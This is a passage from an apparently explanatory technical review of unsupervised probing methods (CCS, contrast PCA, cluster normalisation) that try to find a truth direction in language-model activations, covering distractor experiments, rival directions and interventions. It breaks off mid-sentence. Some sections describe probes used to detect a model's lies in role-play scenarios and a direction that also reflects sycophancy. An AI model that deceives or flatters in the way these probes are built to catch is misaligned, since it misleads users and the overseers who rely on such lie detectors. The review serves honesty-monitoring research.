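If salience decides what a probe finds, making another feature more salient should change the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in several experiments in 2023, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind trained only to predict text. They repeated most of the experiments on T5-11B and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They tested CCS, contrast PCA and k-means, which here sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters, and used a supervised probe as an upper bound. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, including those with a high loss.

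The simplest experiment used IMDb film reviews. The ordinary prompt gives a review and ends by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative", and these two versions form the contrast pair. The modified prompt adds one word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the others. Both texts in a pair get the same word.

The unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, with the modified prompt. Contrast PCA and k-means instead separated the banana reviews from the shed reviews. The CCS runs split into distinct groups, and many of them separated the two kinds of review with 100% accuracy.

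Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a linear probe can use that word to reach a low loss only if the model also represents how it combines with the answer, as in the earlier example of questions about animals. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains that a model may store such combinations along separate directions. For example, one direction could have the value +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations, so that the two texts in every pair have opposite values. Subtracting the means does not remove this feature, because it already averages zero among the "positive" texts and among the "negative" ones.

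Results on other datasets fit this account. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice lay along the top principal component of Chinchilla's differences and the added word along the second. Contrast PCA and k-means still found the topic. CCS found the topic in some runs and the word in others, much as in the example with two features. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, though some of its CCS runs still found them.

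The effect appeared again in a later paper, *Cluster-norm*, which used pairs of random words with six models. On one of them, Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 53% accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews and contrast PCA 51%, while the supervised probe reached 94%. The activations still contained the sentiment information, but the unsupervised methods no longer found it.

### Stating someone's opinion

In their next experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced "Banana" with an opinion, which is more likely to appear in real datasets. They introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees. After each review, the prompt includes a statement that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, chosen at random. This is followed by the question "What do you think?" and an answer.

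On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS runs did not split into groups. A single mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but not on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the researchers had Alice repeat her view in several ways. With five mentions, most of the unsupervised probes on that model predicted her opinion, although the CCS runs were more divided.

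Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not be detecting what Alice believes. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" in two places, as Alice's opinion and as the answer. A feature that tracks only whether the two words match would produce the same results. Repeating Alice's opinion does not separate the two explanations, because it also repeats the word. A better test would express her view in other words, such as "Alice loved it".

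Canavan and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2026, with Llama 3.1 8B and maths problems from the dataset GSM8K. Each prompt shows a correct and an incorrect solution and claims that the first is more correct than the second, and the contrast pair answers "True" or "False". In the modified version, the prompt also reports a professor's answer to the problem. This number matches the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Because the professor gives a number, the model can't recover the professor's view on the claim just by comparing two words. It would have to work out which solution contains the number and then whether the claim favours that solution. The accuracy of most methods still fell by more than 10 percentage points.

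*Cluster-norm* replicated the experiment and found a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, adding Alice's opinion lowered the average accuracy of CCS on sentiment to 56%, but only a few runs followed her opinion, and most of the others were no better than guessing. Contrast PCA still reached 68%, compared with 85% for the supervised probe. On other models Alice's opinion was often a distraction, but less of one than in the original study.

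### Implying an opinion

In a third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did not state Alice's opinion about the text to be classified. The task was again to choose the topic of a DBpedia text from two options, and the prompt opened with three examples of Alice's answers. She answered all three correctly in the ordinary version, but in the modified version she gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "Company".

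Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which end of each probe meant "true". If they had also used the company texts, they might have reversed a probe that gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, making it look correct.

In almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla, the probe gave Alice's answer about companies but still classified the other topics well. This error is harder to attribute to matching words, because the prompt did not state her answer. Contrast PCA and k-means remained accurate on both company and non-company texts, although plots of the activations showed separate clusters for the two.

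The result did not extend to the other models. T5-FLAN-XXL answered both kinds of question accurately under either prompt. On T5-11B, CCS scored much better on companies than on the other topics (about 60%) even with the ordinary prompt, so the probes had mostly learned to recognise companies. *Cluster-norm* could not reproduce the effect on three more models, where CCS stayed accurate. The evidence that unsupervised probes pick up an unstated opinion therefore comes from one model and one method.

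### Changing the instructions

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a comparison with no planted distractor, using three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which language models tend to repeat common misconceptions. The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true. The "professor" prompt adds that a Professor Smith was told to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The "literal" prompt gives the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

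On Chinchilla, the default prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially with contrast PCA and k-means. The literal prompt also did better than the default, so the improvement did not depend on naming a character. The differences between prompts were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance with all three.

Farquhar and colleagues regard these instructions as irrelevant to what the model knows, and conclude that the methods do not detect knowledge. But an instruction to avoid myths may be relevant, because it might cause the model to assess the answers more carefully. The activations would then contain more information about truth, and any probe should do better.

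The replication in *Cluster-norm* helps to settle this. It used Mistral-7B and CommonClaim, another dataset with many misleading statements. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Contrast PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe did equally well with every prompt, so the activations were just as informative about truth under the default prompt. Only the unsupervised methods improved. The simplest explanation is that the instructions made truth more salient. A researcher without labels could not have known which prompt to choose.

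### How much the consistency loss contributes

In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS with those of contrast PCA question by question, averaging over ten CCS runs. If two methods have accuracies r and s and make independent errors, they should agree on a fraction

rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)

of the questions. Two methods that are both 80% accurate would agree on 68%. CCS and contrast PCA agreed more often than this for every model and dataset. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency condition does little.

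However, independence is a weak baseline. Two methods that both track truth would tend to err on the same questions, because some questions are harder for the model. Agreement above chance shows that the methods have something in common, but not that one of the losses is redundant.

Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons, who pointed out earlier in 2023 that contrast PCA was roughly 97–98% as accurate as CCS in the results of Burns and colleagues. This suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the new loss adds little. In the revised version of the study, contrast PCA trails CCS by only about one point, and its margin over the 50% expected from guessing is 95% of CCS's margin. The variant that looks for two tight clusters reached 70.2%.

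Burns and colleagues had noticed the similarity and saw it as encouraging. They argued that truth must be a salient feature if such a simple method can find it, and that this may explain why CCS needs so little data. The two readings are compatible, because truth was often salient in their datasets, but the experiments with added words and opinions show that it need not be elsewhere.

Consistency still matters despite Emmons's point. Contrast PCA rewards it too, through the −2E[XY] term in the variance, and the contrast pairs make this possible. Contrast PCA and CCS can also give very different results. Besides choosing the wrong component for statements about cities, contrast PCA did poorly on two other datasets when Schouten and Bloem used activations from the full stop at the end of each text. It scored only 56% on comparisons and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the median CCS run scored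 92% and 93%. Components that contrast PCA passed over were much more accurate, with the fourth reaching 94% on comparisons and the second reaching 92% on Amazon reviews.

Schouten and Bloem think contrast PCA probably found a direction with high variance overall. Such a direction is like the unrelated positions in the table of invented directions, which contrast PCA ranks above a consistent direction with a smaller spread. The consistency loss can therefore protect CCS from a salient feature only if that feature is inconsistent, which the combination of "Banana" with the answer is not.

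### Distractors that nobody planted

Most of these experiments involved features that researchers had added, but Canavan and colleagues also tested datasets that already contained a competing feature. One of these, LIAR, consists of political statements labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method gave answers that matched leaning better than correctness. The same happened when the prompt asked about correctness, except with one method that combines many PCA components.

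A similar pattern appeared in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled for several kinds of incivility. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the sexually explicit labels. These failures affected CCS and contrast PCA, but also probes trained on easy labelled statements and, on LIAR, direct prompting.

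A distractor can be as simple as length. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the same research, describes a task in which the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, which the post attributes partly to salient features such as the length of the answer.

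Because the methods followed political leaning and toxicity, Canavan and colleagues infer that these are the more salient features. They make the same inference on the maths problems, where the professor's opinion did more harm than changes to punctuation or verb tense. Punctuation changes lowered most methods' scores by at most 5 points, and tense changes by at most 2. Measuring the variance along each feature's direction beforehand would test the explanation more directly, but this requires labels for the competing feature, which a researcher who is unaware of that feature will not have.

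## How many candidate directions there are

Two directions are rival candidates only if they classify some statements differently. Sentiment, political leaning and a character's opinion compete with truth for this reason. A search can also return different directions that classify every statement the same way, and anyone who only wants to sort statements into true and false could use any of them.

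Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, yet projecting onto either one gives a positive value for every true statement and a negative value for every false one. Such directions are functionally equivalent, meaning that they differ in geometry but produce the same labels.

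Probes that seem equivalent on one set of statements can give different answers on another. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained supervised probes on simple facts, using the model LLaMA3-8B. On topics left out of the training data, logistic regression (the standard way to fit a linear probe to labels) reached 94.6% accuracy, and a probe based on the mean difference between the activations of true and false statements reached 92.2%. They then had the model play roles, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, and tested the probes on 104 clear lies and honest replies. Logistic regression fell to 79%, while the mean-difference probe still reached 90.5%, so the two probes must have disagreed about some of these replies.

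### Twenty perpendicular probes

Roger's 2023 post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, was the first attempt to count the directions CCS could return. It covered UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Roger found that one CCS probe trained on all of a model's datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each dataset, so CCS had found something the datasets share.

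To see whether other directions would do equally well, Roger used recursive CCS, a procedure Nora Belrose had suggested. It trains one CCS probe, then a second whose θ must be perpendicular to the first's, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Average accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. The decline was particularly small on UnifiedQA, where accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second.

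Burns suggested that a few bits might be enough to pick out the model's beliefs from the other truth-like features. Choosing one of 20 probes takes only 4.3 bits, but Roger pointed out that sums of these probes are often good probes too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and choosing one takes 20 bits. This calculation counts every combination separately, even if thousands of them give the same labels to all the questions.

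The 20 probes are candidates because they are accurate. An accurate probe may not satisfy the consistency constraint outside its training data, since the loss of Roger's CCS probes on new questions was sometimes above the 0.2 that a constant guess gets.

### Untrained probes and different starting points

Roger also measured the accuracy of untrained probes with a random θ. On some easy datasets they averaged about 75%, counting the better of each probe's two readings. Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with the 50% expected from guessing.

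A rough calculation shows how a random direction can do so well. CCS answers "Yes" when θ·x⁺ is greater than θ·x⁻, so its answer depends only on the difference d = x⁺ − x⁻. Suppose truth accounts for a share s of the variance in these differences, and the rest is spread evenly over many unrelated dimensions. The average accuracy of a random direction is then

½ + arcsin(√s)/π

This gives 53% when s is 1%, 60% when s is 10%, and 75% when s is 50%. A random-probe accuracy of 75% therefore suggests that truth accounts for about half of the variance in the dataset, which would make it extremely salient.

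Burns replied in the comments that high scores for random probes support the idea that truth is salient, but he doubted that they would appear with most models and datasets. He recalled running a narrow test in which random probes did little better than chance. He also noted that in the cases where random probes did best, they reached 75% accuracy while CCS reached 95%, making a fifth as many errors.

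CCS training does not find accurate directions by luck alone. Roger ran CCS with ten random starts on single datasets, and where accuracy was high (UnifiedQA, and GPT-J on film reviews), the runs found roughly the same direction. Roger counts a cosine similarity of 0.4 as quite large, since two random directions in these models typically have a similarity of only 0.02 to 0.03. But "the same direction" is a loose description, because a similarity of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees.

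On GPT-J, CCS on the last layer became much less accurate when Roger added "That's right!" after the answer, although a supervised probe still worked. CCS on activations from eight layers earlier was less sensitive to such additions.

### Why removing one direction is enough

Another of Roger's experiments seems to contradict the recursive one. Roger computed the mean difference between the normalised activations of true and false texts, then removed it by subtracting each activation's component along that direction. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Removing the direction found by CCS lowered accuracy by about one point. If 20 perpendicular directions each carry information about truth, it is surprising that removing a single direction can erase all of that information.

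Alex Mennen resolved the puzzle in a comment on the post. Suppose an activation consists of 20 numbers, each of which is a noisy copy of the same quantity X:

xᵢ = X + εᵢ

Let X be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let the noise εᵢ be independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each number on its own classifies 97.7% of statements correctly, so there are 20 perpendicular directions that work well. The mean difference is (2, 2, …, 2), which points along the average of the 20 numbers. Removing it subtracts this average from each number, leaving

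xᵢ − x̄ = εᵢ − ε̄

where the bar denotes an average. X has cancelled out, and only noise remains. Removing just the first number would leave 19 good copies.

Mennen also gave a general rule that erases what a probe with direction v reads by removing the direction Σv instead of v. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together. Any direction w perpendicular to Σv satisfies wᵀΣv = 0, so positions along w are uncorrelated with positions along v. In the example, the probe that reads only the first number has v = (1, 0, …, 0) and Σv = (1.25, 1, …, 1), which is close to the direction of the average.

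The same reasoning explains why supervised probes failed. After the removal, true and false statements have the same average activation. With equal numbers of each, the slope of the logistic regression loss at θ = 0 is proportional to the difference between the averages, so it is zero. This loss has no other minimum, so the best probe has θ = 0 and outputs 0.5 for every statement. Roger adds that this argument can fail for a classifier trained in some other way, because a few outliers can change an average without changing most of the labels.

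### Whether the probes give the same answers

Burns's main objection was that 20 perpendicular probes may all classify statements the same way. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries will separate them. Burns took the removal experiment as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature.

That experiment cannot show how many candidate directions there are, because 20 different features would give the same result. Suppose each feature matches truth on 92% of questions and the features' errors are independent. The mean difference is again proportional to (1, 1, …, 1), and removing it again leaves no signal that a logistic regression probe can use. Yet any two of these features disagree on about 15% of the questions.

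Roger's accuracy figures don't settle it either. A probe that is 92% accurate and one that is 91% accurate could agree on anywhere from 83% to 99% of questions. Comparing their answers question by question tests this directly and requires no labels. Disagreements scattered among statements close to the cut-off are probably noise, but if they are concentrated in one kind of statement, such as common misconceptions, the probes are rival candidates.

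Burns proposed using the CCS answers to sort the questions into two groups, then taking the mean difference between the groups as a new direction. Repeating this for all 20 probes would test the objection, because probes that give identical answers must produce identical mean differences.

A better measure of similarity would also help. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared two probe directions v and w with

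vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This quantity, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is the correlation between the positions of the statements along the two directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, although most of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.3-70B hardly vary and so hardly affect any answer. In the example with 20 noisy copies, two of the copies have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0 but a correlation of 0.8.

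Ying and colleagues trained supervised probes on different kinds of truth and deception and tested each probe on the others' data. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is chance). The Mahalanobis measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, and ordinary cosine similarity for 56%. The 98% is partly a result of the test's design, because each probe does almost perfectly on its own dataset, and any probe that correlates strongly with it on that dataset must also do well.

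This casts doubt on some claims that models have many separate kinds of truth. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of science questions, school biology and common misconceptions, using the mean difference between right and wrong answers. The three directions were nearly perpendicular in most of the five models, and the researchers concluded that the models represent these kinds of correctness independently. But in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 points over the model's own answer probabilities, while the biology direction did not improve it. A poor estimate of the biology direction could therefore explain the low similarity.

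Their transfer results are better evidence that rival directions really exist. Using the science direction to choose the most plausible ending for a text lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points in three models. On questions about common misconceptions, it raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points, while a direction computed from such questions raised it by 38 to 45.

Ying and colleagues found both equivalent and rival directions in the same model. They used labels to extract five mutually perpendicular directions that were accurate in every domain, much as Roger had done without labels. After removing the general directions, they found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere.

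They also trained a probe on prompts that told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as a lie. On ordinary statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. It seems to have learned to detect whether a statement met the user's expectations, which coincides with truth only when the user expects honesty.

### Ranking directions by relative consistency

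Recursive CCS finds one direction at a time, each from a random start. Schouten and Bloem's method ranks all directions at once and always gives the same result. It is based on relative contrast consistency, which they proposed after finding that the CCS confidence loss favours directions with high variance.

As before, let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along a direction. Their sum is close to zero if the direction is consistent, but also if the activations barely vary along it. Schouten and Bloem therefore compare the variance of the sum with the variance of the texts themselves. One version takes the difference,

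E[(X + Y)²] − (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = 2E[XY]

and the other takes the ratio,

E[(X + Y)²] / (E[X²] + E[Y²])

In both, lower values mean greater consistency. The table applies them to the four invented directions from the discussion of salience.

| Positions of the two texts in a pair | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, at 3 and −3 | −18 | 0 |
| Opposite, at 1 and −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Unrelated, each at 3 or −3 | 0 | 1 |
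| Identical, both at 3 or both at −3 | 18 | 2 |

Unlike contrast PCA, both measures rank the consistent positions at ±1 above the unrelated ones. The difference still ranks directions with a larger spread higher, so a salient and consistent distractor can rank above truth. The ratio ignores spread, which creates another problem. With few contrast pairs and many dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling with exactly opposite positions, so many meaningless directions have a ratio of zero.

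To find the best direction under the difference version, let X⁺ and X⁻ be matrices with one row for the activation of each "Yes" text and each "No" text. Then compute

A = X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

For any unit vector θ, θᵀAθ equals 2XY summed over all pairs. The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least consistent, and each one's eigenvalue is its score. Schouten and Bloem call this a contrastive eigenproblem.

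On Llama-2-7B, both versions matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS gave stable results. On the other datasets, their accuracy mostly fell between the worst and best CCS runs. On SNLI, for example, CCS ranged from 49% to 90%, while the difference version scored 82% and the ratio version 73%. Both versions reached 99% on city statements read at the final full stop, where contrast PCA had scored 51%.

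The eigenvalues provide information that a single CCS probe does not. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger in magnitude than the rest, which suggests that the two texts in each pair differed consistently in only one feature. On SNLI, several had similar magnitudes. Eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, so a researcher without labels could treat an even spread as a warning. Even when one eigenvalue dominates, though, the feature that stands out may not be truth.

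### Sentiment ahead of truth in COPA

Two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two options is the more likely cause or effect of an event. CCS usually did little better than guessing on COPA, although its best run reached 68% accuracy.

Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme positions along the top direction to find out what it represented. One event was "A man cut in front of me in the long line", with the options "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The first option lay at 2.3 and the second at −2.9. In another example, the option in which dinner guests went hungry lay at 3.2, and the one in which they were gracious lay at −2.3. The direction appeared to track whether an option was unpleasant or pleasant. COPA's two options often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility, so either feature can give them opposite values.

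The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The second component of contrast PCA did about as well, at 71%, so finding a better candidate did not require the eigenproblem, though the eigenproblem did show that two candidates were worth checking. Schouten and Bloem identified sentiment by reading examples, but they needed the labels to learn that the second direction was the accurate one.

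Unlike 20 noisy copies of one quantity, sentiment and plausibility are genuine rivals. They disagree whenever the unpleasant option is the more likely one.

### Truth, polarity and the unnegated claim

Negation adds another set of candidate directions. A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Four statements about one city show how polarity interacts with truth.

| Statement | Truth | Truth of the unnegated claim | Polarity |
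|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Italy | − | − | + |
| Paris is not in France | − | + | − |
| Paris is not in Italy | + | − | − |

Each column is the product of the other two. For affirmative statements, truth and the truth of the unnegated claim are identical, so labels for those statements alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

Bürger and colleagues found separate directions for these two properties. They modelled the activation of a statement as

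a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic and its polarity, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G separates true from false statements of either polarity, with an AUROC of 0.98. The direction t_P has an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, because it tracks the unnegated claim.

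A probe trained only on affirmative statements can give any weights g and h to the two directions, as long as g + h is positive. Its accuracy on negated statements depends on g − h. If the directions have equal effects, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones when g and h are equal, and it labels true ones false and false ones true when h is greater. This could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on negated science statements.

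The choice of contrast pairs can exclude one of these rivals, the direction that tracks whether a statement's unnegated claim is true. If each statement is paired with its own negation, the unnegated claim has the same truth value in both texts, so CCS penalises that direction. If the two texts instead name different countries, the truth of the statement and the truth of its unnegated claim change together, and CCS cannot distinguish the rival from the truth direction.

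Schouten and Bloem extended their eigenproblem to all four versions of each city statement. In Llama-2-7B, the first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked the unnegated claim, and the third tracked polarity. These three directions are perpendicular. Bürger and colleagues also learned a separate polarity direction, which their classifier uses to adjust the cut-off for negated statements.

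These directions may not be the only ones. After Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but not about other topics. They conclude that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions whether truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line. Its probes for "is true" and "is false", averaged over 16 models, did not point in exactly opposite directions.

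Models may also differ in whether they have a consistent truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the corresponding negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but did better than chance on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper infers that less capable models lack a consistent truth direction. But Schouten and Bloem found one in Llama-2-7B for statements about cities by using both affirmative and negated statements. The probes may therefore have failed because their training data could not distinguish the candidate directions.

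### Classifying statements and changing their treatment

Even a single property can have two candidate directions. Schouten and Bloem distinguish a classifying direction n, along which true and false statements separate best, from a translation direction t, along which an activation has to move for the model to treat a true statement as false or a false one as true. The two directions coincide only under special conditions.

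Suppose the model records truth along t = (1, 0) and some unrelated feature along f = (0.6, 0.8). An activation is then

x = Tt + Sf

where T is +1 or −1 for truth and S is +3 or −3 for the other feature. The best classifying direction is n = (0.8, −0.6), because it is perpendicular to f and so ignores S. Along n, every true statement lies at 0.8 and every false one at −0.8. Sorting statements by their position along t gets only half of them right, because S also affects that position.

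The direction t is the better choice for changing how the model treats a statement. Adding 2t to a false statement's activation changes T from −1 to +1 and leaves S unchanged. Moving along n far enough to make the same change in T would also lower S by 1.2.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) described this weakness of logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth* and proposed the mean difference as a simple alternative. In the example, the mean difference recovers t exactly. It also equals Σn up to length, and Σn is the direction to remove under Mennen's rule. The classifying and translation directions therefore differ for the same reason that removing a CCS probe's own direction erases so little.

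How far apart the candidate directions are depends on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the honesty directions given by logistic regression and by the mean difference, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model. The paper attributes the lower figure to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples.

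Contrastive eigenproblems do not separate the two directions. Minimising the variance of the sums X + Y should give n, and maximising the variance of the differences X − Y should give t. But subtracting E[X²] + E[Y²] from each variance leaves 2E[XY] to minimise and −2E[XY] to maximise, so both searches return the same direction.

### Using interventions to choose between candidates

If several directions classify equally well, a researcher can change the activations along each one and see whether the model's answers change. Marks and Tegmark found that mean-difference directions were about as accurate as other probes but had more effect on the output. *MURANO* (2026) reproduced part of their experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. The model usually favours "TRUE" over "FALSE" more strongly for true statements than for false ones. Adding the direction to false statements closed 88% of this gap, and subtracting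 it from true ones closed 98%. Marks and Tegmark had reported 85% and 97%.

Interventions can rule out some candidates. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examined ordinary least-squares probes, which have no penalty on large weights. On two testbeds unrelated to CCS, these probes put most of their weight on directions that had almost no effect on the model. On one, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held over 91% of the weight. Probes with a penalty on large weights relied on directions that did have an effect.

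But several candidates can pass the same causal test. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether simple statements were true. They then searched for up to five perpendicular directions that made the model say "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when removed. They also tested random sums of these directions with non-negative weights. With five directions, removing such a sum made almost all correct answers wrong in Qwen2.5-7B and 97% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 27% in Gemma-2-2B. So in the two larger models, infinitely many directions have the required effect.

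These directions might control the word "Yes" instead of truth, since the two always went together in the experiment. Asking the model whether each statement is false would distinguish these explanations. Adding a truth direction should then make the model answer "No", while adding a "Yes" direction should still make it answer "Yes".

A direction that fails a causal test is also hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues added their directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. On average, domain-specific directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05, and the general direction by about 0.93. The effects are small, and the researchers note that the general direction also reflects sycophancy (giving the answer the user wants), which these questions do not involve. They suggest that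 general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for changing a model's behaviour.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast between predicting correctness and steering towards it. They trained a model with three million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by searching and backtracking. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But when they steered the model's attention heads, no method corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and steering with the mean difference corrected 5 but made 4 others wrong. Even vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely did not reliably help.

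A signal can indicate whether the reasoning is on track without containing the information needed to fix it, so these failures do not show that the probes read the wrong thing. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a stable direction matched the answer supported by the evidence in the prompt, but moving along it did not flip the model's "Yes" or "No". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) counted 6,310 verdict-related directions in a Qwen model by looking for components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. It took a separate set of interventions to determine whether each one contributes to the model's verdict, opposes it or has no effect.

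## Normalising activations to remove distractors

Normalisation is meant to remove distractors before the search for a truth direction, whereas interventions help a researcher choose between candidate directions afterwards. CCS and contrast PCA already rely on subtracting each group's mean to remove the effect of the answer word. Later methods extend this step to other distractors, at some risk of also removing the truth signal.

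### What subtracting the group means removes

Subtracting each group's mean gives both groups an average of zero along every direction. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing chosen information from activations, proves that a linear classifier can tell two groups apart better than a constant guess if and only if their means differ. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual loss for logistic regression. The subtraction therefore removes everything a linear probe could use to tell which answer a text ends with.

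Subtracting each group's mean leaves in place any feature that is balanced within the groups. If half of the "Yes" texts are true, truth already averages zero among them, so the subtraction doesn't affect it. Distractors unrelated to the answer word also remain.

### How a shared distractor leaks into the difference

In the experiment that added "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews, both texts in a pair ended with the same added word, so it should have cancelled when the methods compared them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* derives how it can survive. The argument is easiest to follow if each text has three labels:

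- s is +1 if the answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative".
- t is +1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.
- r is +1 if the added word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed".

Suppose the model stores each label along its own direction, and also stores two combinations of labels:

a = sA + tT + rR + srC + trD

The product sr is the combination of answer and added word described earlier. Apart from its sign, it is the exclusive-or of the two labels, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

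Let y be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The "positive" text then has s = 1 and t = y, the "negative" text has s = −1 and t = −y, and r is the same in both. Subtracting one activation from the other gives

a⁺ − a⁻ = 2A + 2yT + 2rC + 2yrD

The added word's own direction, R, has cancelled as expected. If the reviews and words are balanced and unrelated, the average difference is 2A, and subtracting the group means leaves

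x⁺ − x⁻ = 2yT + 2rC + 2yrD

The term 2rC is the leak. The two texts in every pair have opposite values along C, so a probe in that direction has a low CCS loss and sorts the reviews by their added word. If C is longer than T and D, contrast PCA returns C.

Discarding every combination that involves the answer word would also discard truth, because a text is true when its answer matches the review (t = sy). A commenter makes this point on Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), which *Cluster-norm* cites as evidence that models store such combinations.

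The commenters disagree about why a model would store exclusive-ors that seem useless. Some exclusive-ors may be by-products: if the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, a linear probe can pick up the difference. Others may help the model predict text, as a combination with the word "not" plausibly would. In either case, one commenter expects most combinations to be less salient than the features they combine, which would make leaks weaker than truth in many datasets.

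Some of the evidence in that discussion is weak. One commenter's probes on an internal model reached over 90% accuracy on a name and on the sentiment of a review, but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe can reach 75% without an exclusive-or direction by computing "either or both", which is right for three of the four combinations. The added-word experiment is more convincing, because CCS could hardly have separated "Banana" from "Shed" on Chinchilla unless the model stored the combination.

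### Cluster normalisation

The remedy in *Cluster-norm* is to subtract means within groups of similar pairs instead of across the whole dataset. It has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair, m = ½(a⁺ + a⁻).
2. Sort these averages into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from each of them and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same for the "No" activations.
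4. Train CCS or contrast PCA on the normalised pairs.

Burns and colleagues had already normalised each phrasing separately when they trained on several phrasings of a question. Cluster normalisation does something similar for groups that nobody has labelled. It finds these groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of points and does not need the number of clusters in advance. The minimum cluster size was five pairs.

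Averaging is meant to hide truth from the clustering algorithm. The labels s and t have opposite values in the two texts, as do the products sr and tr, so all four terms cancel and leave

m = rR

The averages therefore fall into a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. Within either one, r is constant and the average difference is 2A + 2rC. Subtracting it removes the leak along with the answer word, leaving

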